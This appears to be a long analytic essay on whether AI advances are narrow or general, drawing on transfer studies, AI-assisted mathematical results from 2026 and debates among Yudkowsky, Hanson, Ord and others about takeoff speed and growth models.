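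In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI can often do in a few minutes what used to take dynomight hours, yet it makes dynomight only about 50% more productive at mathematics. The work includes thinking of theorems, proving them, writing them down and reorganising the result, and AI is still bad at some of these tasks. An assistant that instantly did a third of the work but didn't help with the rest would produce a 50% gain, because the work would take two-thirds of the time.

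That figure could rise as people change how they work. As dynomight points out, if batteries cost a hundredth as much, people would find new uses for them and probably rebuild the energy system. If AI made proofs easy to produce, people might likewise find new uses for them and change how mathematics is done, in which case a narrow gain would become broader without any further change to the AI.

### Two ways to become more general

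Breadth can describe a system as well as a gain, and a system can broaden in two ways. A member of the 2014 reading group imagined a mind with four skills, each at level 0 (low), 1 (mediocre), 2 (high) or 3 (very high). The mind could either raise its worst skill to a high level or improve its two best skills.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | Weakest skill | Skills improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
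| At the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | |
| After raising A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| After raising C and D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Both changes add two levels in total. Raising A is better if "more general" means having fewer weak points, while raising C and D is better if it means improving at as many things as possible.

Whether the advance counts also depends on the task. A job that requires at least mediocre ability in all four skills becomes possible only if A improves, while a problem that requires a very high level of C becomes possible only if C improves. Running a business is closer to the first case, and proving a hard theorem is closer to the second. An AI that gets better at proofs and programming but remains very bad at video editing has therefore become more general in the sense that it can solve harder problems, but not in the sense that it can do more jobs that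 require all of these skills.

Another weakness of counting improved skills is that someone has to decide what a single skill is. If we divide A into three smaller skills, raising A improves three skills, so it also beats raising C and D by this count. The same difficulty arises when counting problems under the unlocking definition. Another member of the group noted that people usually have a measure of quality, such as how often a system wins, but often have none for generality.

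### Game-playing programs

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, made a very large gain in a narrow area. Starting with only the rules, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat leading programs at all three. It examined far fewer positions per second than the chess program it beat, so faster search doesn't explain its success. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that plays chess can't play Go or do anything else.

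In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that most people in 2017 expected general intelligence to come from training an agent from scratch on increasingly hard tasks. Projects on Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 followed this approach and produced agents that were superhuman at the tasks they trained on but not generally intelligent.

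AlphaZero's learning procedure was much broader than the players it produced. It worked for three different games, and DeepMind later adapted it to build the system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, one of Ord's examples of AI helping to improve AI. Chollet distinguishes a skill program from the system that produces it. In his terms, the trained Go player is a skill program with one skill, while the procedure that trained it can produce many such programs. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero was a qualitative advance may be judging different things, some the trained player and others the procedure.

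Even the procedure works only where there are exact rules and a clear winner. Clark says developers have returned to building agents, but now start from large models already trained on enormous amounts of text. An AI mathematician built this way begins with broad knowledge and then becomes very good at mathematics, so we can't assume it will be as narrow as AlphaZero.

### Carry-over in people

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which would put the average player ahead of roughly 69% of non-players. This could be because chess makes people more intelligent or because more intelligent people take it up. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) tried to find out by combining the results of many experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and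 use information for a short time. They examined whether the children improved at other things, such as mathematics, reading and intelligence tests.

The trained children seemed at first to do better on tests. Some experiments compared them with children who did nothing special, and others with an "active" control group, which did a different new activity. The second design is better, since children may do well on a test simply because they feel excited or expect to improve.

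| Training | Average gain elsewhere | Against children who did nothing special | Against an active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The figures are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.25 would move an average child ahead of about 60% of the group, and a gain of 0.03 would move them ahead of about 51%. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 even against active control groups. Sala and Gobet concluded that skills carry over between closely related tasks but very rarely between distant ones. A chess expert knows tens of thousands of patterns of pieces that are useful only in chess.

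The result for music is in dispute. Sala and Gobet again found no effect in a later paper, but Bigand and Tillmann reanalysed its data in *Near and far transfer*. They argued that the paper had mixed closely related skills with distant ones and had been inconsistent about which results to leave out. After correcting for this, Bigand and Tillmann found a significant effect.

These experiments tested whether practising one skill strengthens the mind in general, and it seems hardly to. They provide much less evidence about whether an idea learned in one field is useful in others. Sala and Gobet favour the explanation that training in one field helps in another to the extent that the two share elements. An idea such as Bayes' rule is an element that medicine, law and engineering share, so someone who learns it can use it in all three, even if learning it doesn't improve their memory or general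 intelligence.

### Mathematical training in language models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked a similar question about AI. They tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most failed to transfer their gains to other fields. To learn why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, while another learned by reinforcement and was rewarded only for reaching the right answer.

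| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Each figure is the average of four tests. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning, and the last column includes conversation and following instructions. Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved at everything else, while the copy that imitated solutions lost more than half of its ability at the simpler tasks.

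The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than they look, because most come from the planning test. The original model scored 10.7% on it and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%, which suggests that the original may have lost marks for something simple, such as giving answers in the wrong form. Without that test, there is still some carry-over from reinforcement learning, which raises the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, but imitation raises it only to 37.5%.

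Huan and colleagues summarised carry-over with a single number:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that training on mathematics helped elsewhere, but its size can mislead. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without extended reasoning, scored 741.5 for other reasoning. Its mathematics score had risen only from 27.7% to 32.3%, so the index divided a large gain on the planning test by a very small number.

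Reinforcement learning also changed the model less. It mostly affected how the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation affected many words unrelated to the problem. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable, since a method that changes little will also do little damage. But the controlled experiment used only one fairly small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

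More recent evidence is less controlled. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* describes a disagreement from February 2026. Patel doubted that training on tasks with checkable answers would produce general ability. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that plenty of what models learned this way already carried over to other tasks. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Amodei but thought that models do less well outside the tasks they were trained on.

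In *The short age of dragon riders*, the physicist Tilloy (2026) judges that by November public models were better than most theoretical physicists, Tilloy included, at most technical tasks. They could do complex calculations, work out long proofs and turn well-defined problems into code. But they were worse than the best researchers at choosing good questions and finding the creative idea that gets someone out of a dead end. Theoretical physics shares so much with mathematics that the models' improvement may be like memory training helping people with other memory tasks. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from mathematical training, because developers train their models on many other things.

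### Three mathematical results of 2026

Suppose we place *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how large this count can be. A line of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid does a little better, with about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* also grows, though extremely slowly, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this would happen for every arrangement.

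OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is positive and doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, *n*^δ reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10⁷¹, so the discovery matters for theory but has no practical use in arranging real points.

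The method came from algebraic number theory, an unexpected field. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The AI replaced these with larger and larger number systems, whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at the right distance. OpenAI says the AI was a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics.

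The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture. A formula can turn three numbers into three other numbers using only addition and multiplication. A certain test, based on the formula's rates of change, can show that different inputs near each other always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if a formula passes this test, any two different inputs give different outputs, however far apart, and that the same holds for any number of variables.

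In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formula with three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer and report that the announcement credits Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the formula. Readers can confirm by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0).

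The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought it very unlikely that the counterexample could be found easily by trying enough formulas, even though it is easy to check. For the formula to pass the test, as many as 1,329 quantities have to cancel out at once, far more than the number of coefficients one can adjust.

A third result followed in November, when Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that the proof took 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The length of an AI's first proof is therefore a poor guide to how much thought the result requires.

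### How new the ideas were

Nine mathematicians commented on the first of these results in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They were all impressed, but disagreed about what the AI had contributed. Thomas Bloom thought people had missed the construction because it required an unlikely combination of circumstances, in which a good mathematician spent a lot of time on the problem, tried to disprove something almost everyone believed, kept exploring unusual number systems, and knew enough of the relevant theory. The AI succeeded through great patience and wide knowledge. Bloom also thought some people in the field might be a little disappointed, because the result introduced no powerful new tools for geometry.

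Melanie Matchett Wood went further, believing that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had worked on it for as long as they spent studying the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. On this view, the AI did what a well-organised group could have done, so much of its advantage was in knowledge and effort.

There is also evidence that finding the counterexample took ingenuity. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build one of this type and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but the approach seemed frightening and often doesn't work out. Sawin explained that the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid doesn't indicate that changing the number system would help. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and saw that it tried many different ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded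 that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

Timothy Gowers asked what human mathematicians can do that AI can't, and answered that the difference was almost certainly "quantitative rather than qualitative". He expected that people could at most do some things more efficiently, and wasn't sure even of that. To compare the difficulty of proofs, he imagined giving an expert hints, such as "look for a counterexample" or "generalise the best known construction", until the expert could finish the proof alone. He suspected that an expert would need only a few hints for this result. An earlier breakthrough on a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have required many more because it involved several surprising ideas.

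Gowers's measure can support a stronger conclusion than the one he drew. If each hint answers a yes-or-no question, each extra hint doubles the number of possibilities that someone without hints has to search. A mind that guessed the right hints without this search would therefore pass the strict test for a qualitative gain, even though a slower mind could in principle find the same proofs.

The formula for the Jacobian counterexample came without an explanation, and mathematicians worked one out afterwards. In Tao's version, multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one produces a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But a slight change to a pair barely moves the factors, so it remains clear which factor was the original linear expression. The formula therefore gives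 different outputs for nearby inputs and can still give the same output for distant ones.

The explanation may prove more useful than the formula, because other mathematicians can try the same trick on new problems. But the explanation is still incomplete. Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the construction fits into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the two-variable case of the conjecture was still open when he wrote. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formula, but not why those terms have the coefficients they do.

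### From mathematics to AI research

Patel had once been sceptical that superintelligence was close. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he announced a change of mind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which there is a prize of a million dollars, in 88 hours.
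2. It did so without much ability to ask deep questions or create new fields. It succeeded through persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas, in a subject where it can check its answers.
3. AI research is similar. A researcher can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better.
4. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
5. Better ways of building AI help with almost everything, so an advance in this one field will soon produce systems that match the best experts in every field.

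Patel expected the last step by 2030. The argument relies on the difference between the field an advance comes from and the fields it helps. A better training method comes from one narrow field, but the systems it produces may improve at many things. The transformer was first used for translation, and developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, but both later helped with many other tasks.

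The third step is stronger than it may look. Patel accepts Ord's criticism that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mainly because working on it may lead to new theories, while AI companies are happy to use a method that works even if nobody knows why. Patel also mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If he is right, the kind of search that AI now does well could have produced one of the field's biggest advances.

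One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that progress depends on first turning vague goals into something measurable, and on finding the right data. Patel replied that researchers already have good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and could use others, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game that is new to it. He and a student, Jerry Han, also compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, and neither task requires expertise outside machine learning.

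### Abilities built field by field

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. In his view, AI systems become good at what they can practise. Developers now create much of that practice one piece at a time. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on a task that corrects a single weakness in a leading model. If each ability requires work like this, an advance in mathematics is evidence of little beyond extensive practice in mathematics.

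Reed mainly argues that most fields lack the necessary material. The internet contains vast amounts of computer code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. The political biographies in a model's training data describe how presidents came to power, but predicting the text of these biographies perfectly wouldn't enable the model to win an election.

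Automated researchers could try to simulate the missing experience, but they would need a way to tell whether the simulation was right. Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In business, the information may not exist until customers decide what to buy. Reed therefore expects AI to become broadly capable only as people use it throughout the economy.

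He wrote this in May 2026, and some of his evidence is out of date. He had seen no convincing sign that reinforcement learning would generalise, but Huan and colleagues had already found some carry-over in a small model. Tilloy's experience also suggests that technical ability now extends well beyond pure mathematics. But people can check answers in theoretical physics and programming, as they can in mathematics. Patel's example of the video editor supports Reed, because judging an edit requires taste and an audience.

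Patel and Reed reach different conclusions, but both think that data matters a great deal and that current systems are uneven. They disagree about whether a better learning method could make up for missing practice. A person can learn an unfamiliar job quickly with little relevant experience, so such methods are possible in principle. Reed replies that nobody can develop one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. New video games would provide some variety, but it is unclear whether success at them would carry over to running a company.

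In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is skeptical of a rapid change for a different reason. He doubts that better AI researchers could keep making enough progress with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, puts that chance above 50%.

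Erdil expects considerable progress by the end of 2027. He forecasts that AI will by then be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Beating every game wouldn't show that an AI learns them as quickly as a person, which is the test Patel proposed. But if a single system did it without separate training for each game, Reed's view that abilities are added one at a time would be much harder to defend.

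### What each definition counts

The three definitions give different verdicts on a mathematical idea, a Go program and an AI mathematician.

| | Residual definition | Threshold definition | Unlocking definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Yes | No | Yes |
| A trained Go program | Yes, compared with earlier programs | No | No, though its training method may qualify |
| An AI mathematician | Probably, in part | Probably not | Yes within mathematics, less clear beyond it |

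Under the residual definition, an advance doesn't have to be broad to count. Faster search doesn't explain a Go program's better judgement of positions, so that improvement counts even if the program can do nothing else. For an AI mathematician, patience and wide knowledge explain some of the advantage, and on Wood's view they would explain most of it. Shankar's reading of the model's reasoning suggests that they don't explain all of it.

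Under the threshold definition, calculus isn't a qualitative gain because people could already reason and learn before they had it, and the Go program isn't one because it gains no general capacity. The first time an AI solved a famous open problem without help looks more like steady progress than the crossing of a threshold, though one could argue otherwise. AI systems had already solved easier open problems by then, and Gowers couldn't name an ability that mathematicians have and current models completely lack.

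Breadth matters most under the unlocking definition. An AI mathematician qualifies easily if the problems are mathematical, since these are numerous and varied, and physics and programming extend the range further. Patel's argument would extend that range to almost everything, but only through new AI systems that somebody still has to design and train. In Bostrom's terms, those further abilities are within the AI mathematician's indirect reach, so they don't make it better at, for example, editing video today.

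## What arguments about takeoff need from qualitative gains

Patel's route from mathematics to AI research to everything else is a recent version of the argument for a fast takeoff, which goes back to I. J. Good. Without the details that vary between authors, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will become able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI will then do that research faster or better, so progress will speed up.
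3. Further improvements won't get harder quickly enough to cancel this effect.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or data, will stop the process until AI is far beyond human ability.
5. So AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

None of these premises refers to a qualitative gain, and people who accept the argument disagree about whether it needs one. Some think more labour is enough, because once AI can do research, a company can run millions of AI researchers and speed up progress even if none of them is cleverer than the people they replace. Others expect large jumps, in which a single insight into how thinking works gives an AI most of its gain in intelligence at once. Better ideas could also get around limits on computing power, because an AI that learns to think better with the chips it has needn't wait years for new ones.

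If large insights turned out to be very rare, a sudden jump would be unlikely, but millions of AI researchers might still make rapid progress through small improvements. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 blog post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

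### The growth equation

A common way to model the loop between better AI and faster research is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is AI capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* describes how much present capability helps with further progress. The table below assumes that *k* is 1 and that *A* starts at 1, with time in years.

| *r* | Effect of doubling *A* on the speed of progress | Years until *A* is 1,000 | Years until *A* is 1 million |
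|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 999 | 999,999 |
| ½ | 41% faster | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | Twice as fast | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | Four times as fast | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

When *r* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before, even though progress may be speeding up in absolute terms. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and *A* passes every finite number before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and in the last row of the table it comes one year after the start. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation might still fit well for a while before something stops the growth.

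To see where *r* might come from, Ord starts with a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number *β* represents ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

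Now suppose that AI does the research, and let *A* measure how efficiently it uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips, *C*, can then run *C* × *A* AI researchers, so every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Putting this number in place of *L* gives the original growth equation, with

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

So *r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, whenever the extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hurts. For instance, if *λ* is 0.6, *r* is 1.2 when *β* is 0.4 and 0.8 when *β* is 0.8.

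This is the "labour explosion" that Ord distinguishes from an intelligence explosion, because *A* now measures how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives a similar example with robots. Each step up a scale of energy use lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, but the next step needs only twice as much work, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes a century, the second takes 20 years and the third takes four. On those assumptions, infinitely many steps would fit into 125 years, even if no robot became a better inventor.

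The mathematics therefore allows an explosion with no qualitative gains. But Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present-day systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and progress may level off on tasks that nobody can score cleanly. The best possible neural network may also be far less capable than some other design running on the same chips. In either case, a qualitative gain might let the explosion continue after extra labour has stopped helping. Other limits would remain under any design, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

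### The length of each cycle

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous. In practice, a company uses each finished model to help build the next, and the wait for the next model to be ready makes a surprisingly large difference.

Take the case in the last row of the table, where *k* is 1, *r* is 2 and *A* starts at 1. In the continuous version, *A* reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it becomes infinite at the end of the year. If the improvements arrive only once a year, each new value is the old value plus its square:

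1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

The next number is above 3 million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but *A* is still finite in every year.

Ord proves a general version of this result. When improvement comes in steps, *A* can pass every finite number by a fixed date only if the time each cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, wouldn't fit into any fixed period, because their sum grows without limit. Adding 1 to *A* each cycle is sufficient if the cycles shrink quickly enough, while even multiplying *A* by 2^*A* each cycle is insufficient if they don't.

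A qualitative innovation increases the gain from one cycle, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the next one. So the most extreme kind of explosion depends on speed, and better thinking would contribute mainly by finding ways to save time. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can revise the software that surrounds it in seconds, but if nothing else about the AI changes, those revisions probably soon stop helping.

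Takeoff could still be dangerously fast without a singularity. In the yearly example, *A* rises 1,806-fold in four years. Ord also points out that if AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Such a speedup would require neither a qualitative gain nor accelerating growth.

### Yudkowsky on recursion and insight

Yudkowsky described an intelligence explosion driven by speed alone in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagined chip engineers whose minds run on the chips they design. If chip speeds double after every 18 months of the engineers' own time, the second doubling takes nine months of outside time and the third takes four and a half. All the doublings would fit into three years if there were no physical limits.

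He contrasted these engineers with real ones, who use computers but don't run on them. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers machines from ten years in the future would hardly change their pace, perhaps speeding it up from one doubling every 18 months to one every 17. (A reader objected that designing modern chips requires simulations that old computers couldn't run.) If the engineers' minds ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster.

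But Yudkowsky didn't find this scenario very interesting, because the minds in it are "merely faster". He thought better-designed minds scale differently. A chimpanzee has around a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a person does in one. His own case for a fast takeoff relied on an AI improving the design of its own thinking, so that each improvement made it better at finding the next.

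Most programs that work on themselves don't improve much. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to find a further improvement a fifth as large, and so on. The gains are 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on, which add up to 25%. For a program to take off, each improvement has to lead to at least as much further improvement, just as each neutron in Fermi's reactor had to produce at least one more on average. Yudkowsky expected insight to make this possible.

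But as he conceded in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, nobody can double the power of calculus by repeating Newton's feat, so there is no reason to expect *k* or *r* to stay constant. He suggested ignoring the details of a self-improving AI's individual improvements and asking how much further improvement each one causes on average. This seems reasonable if there are many improvements and they are fairly regular. If a takeoff depended on three or four great insights, an average would not help much to predict when the next one would come.

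### Hanson on many small innovations

Robin Hanson thinks improvements are normally numerous and modest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2008 onwards. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an enormous impact, but they disagreed about how likely a single hand-built AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

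Hanson's main historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. Yet the team didn't pull ahead of everyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

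Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool improves something by 50%, the team gets 2.5% better if that thing accounts for 5% of its performance, and 25% better if it accounts for half. Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing, but the brain still has to think of the sentences. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would improve the larger part of the work.

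By 2011 Hanson thought the dispute depended on how many powerful insights about thinking in general remained undiscovered. Yudkowsky argued that there were probably many, citing people's systematic errors in reasoning, the invention of science, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, so errors don't show that a much better design exists. He thought that science had required a large enough community, not a new kind of brain, and that culture explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

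Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city has many design flaws, but few people would move to a better-planned city elsewhere, because most of a city's value is in what it contains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to phone numbers. Dialing 90% of his number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him, and getting 90% of a mind's design right may not produce 90% of its ability.

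They also disagreed about Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It was recursive in the way Yudkowsky described, but it eventually stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, while its creator, Douglas Lenat, thought it lacked knowledge and spent years on a successor, Cyc, into which people entered facts by hand. Hanson considered Lenat's explanation reasonable, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc didn't even work as well as Eurisko. Today's language models don't clearly support either side, since they know far more than Cyc did but acquired most of that knowledge through a general method of learning.

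### Can anyone measure the size of the steps?

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, surpassed human Go players without using what people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky saw this as strong evidence for his side of the takeoff debate. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson answered that one large advance shouldn't much change anyone's view of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's view of the usual size of earthquakes. Two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

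Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in AI comes in unusually large lumps. In most fields, a few papers get a large share of the citations, and the pattern is nearly the same in every field once each paper's citation count is divided by the field's average. He reasoned that if AI progress were unusually lumpy, citations should be more unequal in AI than in other fields, but he expected that they wouldn't be.

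The test has a weakness, which Hanson partly acknowledged. Citations may depend on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case every field would show the same pattern whatever the size of its advances. A reader raised a deeper problem with the example of the first atomic bomb, which needed many separate improvements. None added to the explosive yield on its own, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Many small innovations can therefore produce one large jump in what a system can do, so we can't tell how abrupt a takeoff would be by counting innovations.

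In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson said the sudden scenario depends on several unlikely assumptions. Very large single advances are rare, as are advances that improve abilities broadly and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. He thought all three together would be much rarer. The transformer arguably met the first two conditions, but its inventors published it and their competitors soon used it.

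Hanson does expect rapid change once AI can replace almost all human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world instead of starting in one system. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if he is right about the size of innovations. Their size would matter more for whether one company or AI could get far ahead of all the others.

### Cannell's limits on efficiency

Cannell's objection is about speed. His formula in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* implies that an AI can become vastly more capable within days only if its software, hardware or supply of energy and money improves by several orders of magnitude in that time.

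Yudkowsky argued that hardware could be much more efficient than the brain, which uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computing. Cannell replied that practical machines can't get near that minimum. This minimum applies to fully reversible computers, which would probably have to sacrifice size or reliability to reach it.

Cannell also estimated a limit on how quickly an AI could retrain itself. In 2023, he thought the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He assumed that each new level of ability takes ten times as much training as the last. If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations, even an AI that controlled every chip couldn't reach the next level within a week. If it takes only 10²⁴, Cannell thought the AI might rise three levels in a week, although by his own figures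 the third would take until nearly the end of the second week. The supply of chips has grown a great deal since then, so retraining would now be faster, but the same reasoning applies.

Cannell also thought better software was unlikely to bring a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude. He argued that evolution explored brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar solutions, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered much the same ones. He also pointed to the history of video games, where each new generation of hardware made new techniques possible and programmers found most of them within a few years. Even a very clever programmer could not make an old Atari console run the latest graphics software.

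This is a good argument against finding a vastly better program for a fixed job on fixed hardware. It is weaker when applied to thinking, because evolution explored only designs that cells can build and a body can feed. Cannell also said he had found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement, but that AI would need much of this just to become powerful.

Some commenters thought that Cannell's retraining limit assumed the wrong kind of cycle. One expected AI researchers to improve systems mostly by adjusting and combining existing parts, which takes much less time than training from scratch. Cannell answered that large training runs would still matter as long as they were the main way models gained lasting knowledge. Another commenter expected software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before new hardware became necessary, including a roughly hundredfold gain over six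 to twelve months. The commenter found this scary, even though it is far slower than the scenario Cannell was arguing against.

The commenter who had disputed Cannell's claim about culture argued that the labels "qualitative" and "quantitative" matter less than how much intelligence fits into a given amount of computing, and how soon. That is mostly right for forecasting total progress. One insight that makes training ten times more efficient has the same effect as about 47 small improvements of 5% each. But the single insight could arrive overnight, and one company could more easily keep it to itself than it could the 47 small improvements.

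Another limitation of Cannell's formula is that it treats intelligence as a single number, so a better idea can only multiply the output of each operation. No single multiplier describes the effect of an idea that passes the strict test for a qualitative gain, as Cook's definitions did for proofs about pigeonholes.

### Where past gains in AI came from

Training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of steps in AI. The researchers estimate that two changes produced most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They compare gains on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, brings the share to 88%. Most of the other changes each improved efficiency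 by a factor of less than 1.5.

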